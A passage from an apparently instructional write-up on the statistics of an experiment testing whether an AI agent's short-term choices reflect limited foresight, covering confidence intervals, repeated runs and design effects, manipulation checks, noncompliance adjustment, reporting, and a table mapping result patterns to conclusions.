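This calculation uses an approximation that works best for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for fewer than a few hundred data points, and 200 per group is near that limit. Newcombe's method, which is built for smaller samples, gives a similar interval here, from about 20 to 39.

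The result meets the plan's conditions. The interval lies above 10 points. The forecast group chose the long-term option 67% of the time with the later zero and 65% without it, compared with 36% for the placebo group in both wordings. In the changed environment, the forecast lowered the share from 25% to 12%, a fall of 13 points (interval about 5 to 21). The agent therefore moved towards whichever option the forecast favoured.

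The experimenter can conclude that limited foresight contributed substantially to the agent's short-term choices. With the placebo, the agent chose the short-term option in 64% of scenarios, and the content of the forecast lowered that rate by 30 percentage points. The study can't show whether the agent was unable to look ahead or just didn't, because no group was told to think ahead.

Using the same 200 scenarios in both conditions would probably have given a narrower interval. Some scenarios favour the long-term option more than others, and a paired comparison removes much of this variation. If the choices in the two conditions were correlated at 0.3, Miller's formula for paired data would give an interval of about 22 to 38. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing when comparing models on the same questions.

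### Why repeated runs are not new scenarios

Running 20 scenarios ten times each would also produce 200 choices per group, but they would contain much less information. An agent that picks the long-term option in one run of a scenario will probably pick it in the next, because the business, the payments and the delay are the same. Treating such runs as independent is called pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for its cost, the design effect:

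1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent scenarios they are worth.

Suppose the agent's chance of picking the long-term option is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across scenarios. Then ρ is one third. Ten runs per scenario give a design effect of 4, so the 200 choices give as much information as 50 independent ones. The standard error doubles, and the interval of 21 to 39 widens to about 11 to 49. More runs per scenario hardly help, because even unlimited runs of the 20 scenarios would give no more information than 60 independent choices.

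In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with this spread and 20 runs of each. The correct standard error for the average success rate was 7.3 points. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points, which is too small by a factor of about 2.9.

Scenarios that share a template cause the same problem. If the experimenter made 200 scenarios by changing the product names in 20 stories, the study has closer to 20 independent scenarios than 200. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *GYROval* notes that the standard corrections for such groups tend to understate the uncertainty with fewer than about 50 groups.

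Repeated runs do reduce the randomness within each scenario. In one of Miller's examples, which has the same even spread, running every question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and additional runs can cut it by at most two thirds in total. The experimenter should average the runs of each scenario, then calculate the standard error from those averages.

All this assumes that the experimenter wants to know how the agent behaves in similar scenarios generally. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes this from performance on the particular questions in a test. If only those 20 scenarios matter, the experimenter can make the answer as precise as they like by adding more runs.

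### When the forecast does not get through

The 30 points are an average over all the trials with a forecast, including those where the agent misread or disbelieved it. Suppose the experimenter's checks, run on copies of the conversations, show that the agent understood and believed the forecast in 150 of the 200 trials, or 75%.

Dropping the other 50 trials could create a false effect. Suppose the forecast has no influence, and the agent picks the long-term option in 60 of 100 easy scenarios and 12 of 100 hard ones, or 36% overall. If the agent passes the checks in every easy scenario but in only half of the hard ones, dropping the failures leaves 66 long-term choices in 150 trials. That is 44%, so the forecast would appear to have added 8 points.

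Dropping failures from both groups doesn't reliably solve this, because the remaining groups may not be comparable even when the failure rates are equal. In *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) repeated a survey experiment about nuclear weapons. Similar shares of people failed the check in two of its groups (6.4% and 7.5%), but women made up 24.9% of the failures in one and 63.7% in the other.

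The main result should therefore stay at 30 points, which compares complete groups that the experimenter formed at random. To estimate the effect where the forecast did get through, the experimenter can write the overall effect as a weighted average, as *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* does for people who do and don't follow a treatment:

30 = 0.75 × (effect where understood and believed) + 0.25 × (effect elsewhere).

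If the forecast changes nothing in the other trials, the last term is zero, and the effect where the agent understood and believed the forecast is

30 / 0.75 = 40 points.

*Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* derives the same division for medical trials. The interval is wide, about 27 to 53 points, because both the 30 and the 0.75 are estimates.

The assumption that the forecast has no effect in trials where the agent fails the comprehension check can easily be wrong. An agent that thinks the late payment arrives at every step will fail the check, yet it may pick the long-term option because of the forecast. If the forecast added 20 points in the failed trials, the effect in the others would be (30 − 5) / 0.75, or about 33 points. Aronow and colleagues point out that researchers can't verify this assumption directly from the experiment's data.

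An agent should count as believing the forecast if it gives it at least the lowest weight that could change its choice in that scenario. *Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions* gives similar advice for treatments, which is to count someone as having used a treatment if partial use could have helped them. For options A and B, a patient agent that had overlooked the late payment switches once it gives the forecast a weight above 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, some agents would count as disbelievers even though the forecast had changed their choice.

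### The short-term choices that remain

Suppose the agent understood and believed the forecast in 150 trials, and chose the long-term option in 114 of them (76%). It still chose the short-term option in the other 36 (24%). This matches the earlier estimate, since 36% plus 40 points is 76%. That addition assumes that, without the forecast, the agent would have chosen the long-term option equally often in trials that passed the checks and trials that failed. Counting the choices directly doesn't require this assumption.

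These 36 choices could come from a short-horizon preference, a knowing-doing gap or random variation. A useful next step is to run all 150 scenarios ten more times with the forecast. If the agent nearly always picks the short-term option in about 36 scenarios and rarely does in the rest, something about those 36 determines the choice. If it picks the short-term option about a quarter of the time in every scenario, the choice is partly random. Rerunning only the original 36 would mislead, because the agent chose the short-term option in some of them by chance and would choose it less often on a rerun, even with the same prompt.

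If the agent makes its short-term choices mostly in scenarios with long delays, the experimenter should vary the delay and the late payment to estimate a discount factor. If the delay makes no difference, a better next test is to have a program carry out the agent's choice.

### Changing one number at a time

Suppose the reversed condition had produced 60% long-term choices instead of 12%. The forecast would then have raised the share in the changed environment from 25% to 60%, even though it showed that the short-term option was better. The agent might have taken the forecast as a hint or misread the payments. Either could also explain the 30-point effect in the normal environment, so that effect would no longer be good evidence of limited foresight. The experimenter should next look at the agent's answers to the addition check.

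If the placebo result were 62% instead of 36%, the forecast's content would account for only 4 points, with an interval from about −5 to 13. Text with no information about delayed outcomes would produce nearly all of the improvement over the 30% with no added text. The extra text might have made the agent more careful, or the placebo might have contained an accidental hint. The experimenter could not conclude that the agent has good foresight, because a real effect of up to 13 points would still be plausible.

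If the agent had understood and believed the forecast in only 20% of trials, the adjustment would give 30 / 0.2 = 150 points, which is impossible because a share can't rise by more than 100 points. Even if the forecast had reversed the choice in every one of those trials, the overall share would have risen by only 20 points. A 30-point rise would mean either that the checks missed many trials in which the agent did believe the forecast, or that the forecast also influenced the agent in trials where it didn't.

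A low rate of belief would more often come with a small effect. If the forecast group had chosen the long-term option 42% of the time, the effect would be 6 points, and dividing by 0.2 would give 30. But the interval would run from about −18 to 78, so we would learn almost nothing about how the agent responds to a forecast it believes.

Finally, suppose the forecast group had chosen the long-term option 96% of the time with the later zero and 36% without it. The average would still be 66% and the effect 30 points, but neither wording would have produced an effect of that size. An experimenter who had tried only the longer wording would have reported an effect of 60 points. The later zero might have drawn attention to an outcome the agent already knew about, or the shorter forecast might have been unclear. Comprehension checks on each wording would help to decide between these explanations.

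### What to disclose

A report should let readers repeat the study and see what else the experimenter tried. Vaccaro asks for the exact model version and settings, the complete prompts, the history of the pilot, and the results for every wording and model in the plan. Providers can change how a model behaves without changing its name, so Vaccaro also encourages researchers to save all inputs and outputs.

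*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a procedure that begins with the goals of an evaluation and ends with a report explaining every departure from the plan. A departure can be reasonable. For example, if the experimenter discovers that ten scenarios contain wrong payments, removing them from every group is better than keeping them, but the report should give the result with and without them.

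A foresight test needs some further details:

- how the experimenter computed the consequences, which continuation policy they assume, and how often the forecasts were wrong
- the number of scenarios, templates and runs per scenario, and how the standard errors take them into account
- the number of short-term, long-term and invalid answers in each condition, for each wording
- the questions in the comprehension and belief checks, the pass threshold, and the results in every condition
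- the unadjusted effect alongside any adjusted one, with the assumption behind the adjustment

### From results to conclusions

In this table, a forecast "has an effect" if the 95% interval for its difference from the placebo lies above zero. Unless noted otherwise, the agent understood and believed most forecasts, and results were similar across wordings.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
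| The forecast has an effect, and the agent rarely picks the long-term option in the reversed condition | Limited foresight contributed to the short-term choices |
| The same, and an instruction to think ahead works as well as the forecast | The agent can look ahead in this task but often doesn't |
| The same, but near-term outcomes alone work as well as the full forecast | Cannot tell; information about the late payment may not have caused the change |
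| The forecast has an effect, but the agent also picks the long-term option more often in the reversed condition | Cannot tell; the agent may be following a hint or misreading the payments |
| The forecast and the placebo both raise long-term choices by about the same amount | The added text changed the choice; cannot tell whether foresight is limited |
| The forecast has little effect, and the agent still mostly picks the short-term option | A short-horizon preference or a knowing-doing gap is likely; cannot tell whether foresight is also limited |
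| The forecast has little effect, and the agent seldom understood or believed it | Cannot tell |
| The effect is larger than the share of trials in which the agent understood and believed the forecast | The checks or the assumption behind the adjustment must be wrong; cannot tell how much of the effect comes from foresight |
| The forecast has an effect under only one wording | Cannot tell without more wordings and a comprehension check on each |
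| The agent nearly always picks the long-term option without added text | The agent doesn't need the forecast here; cannot tell how it would do in a harder task |
| The interval includes both zero and a large effect | Cannot tell without more independent scenarios |
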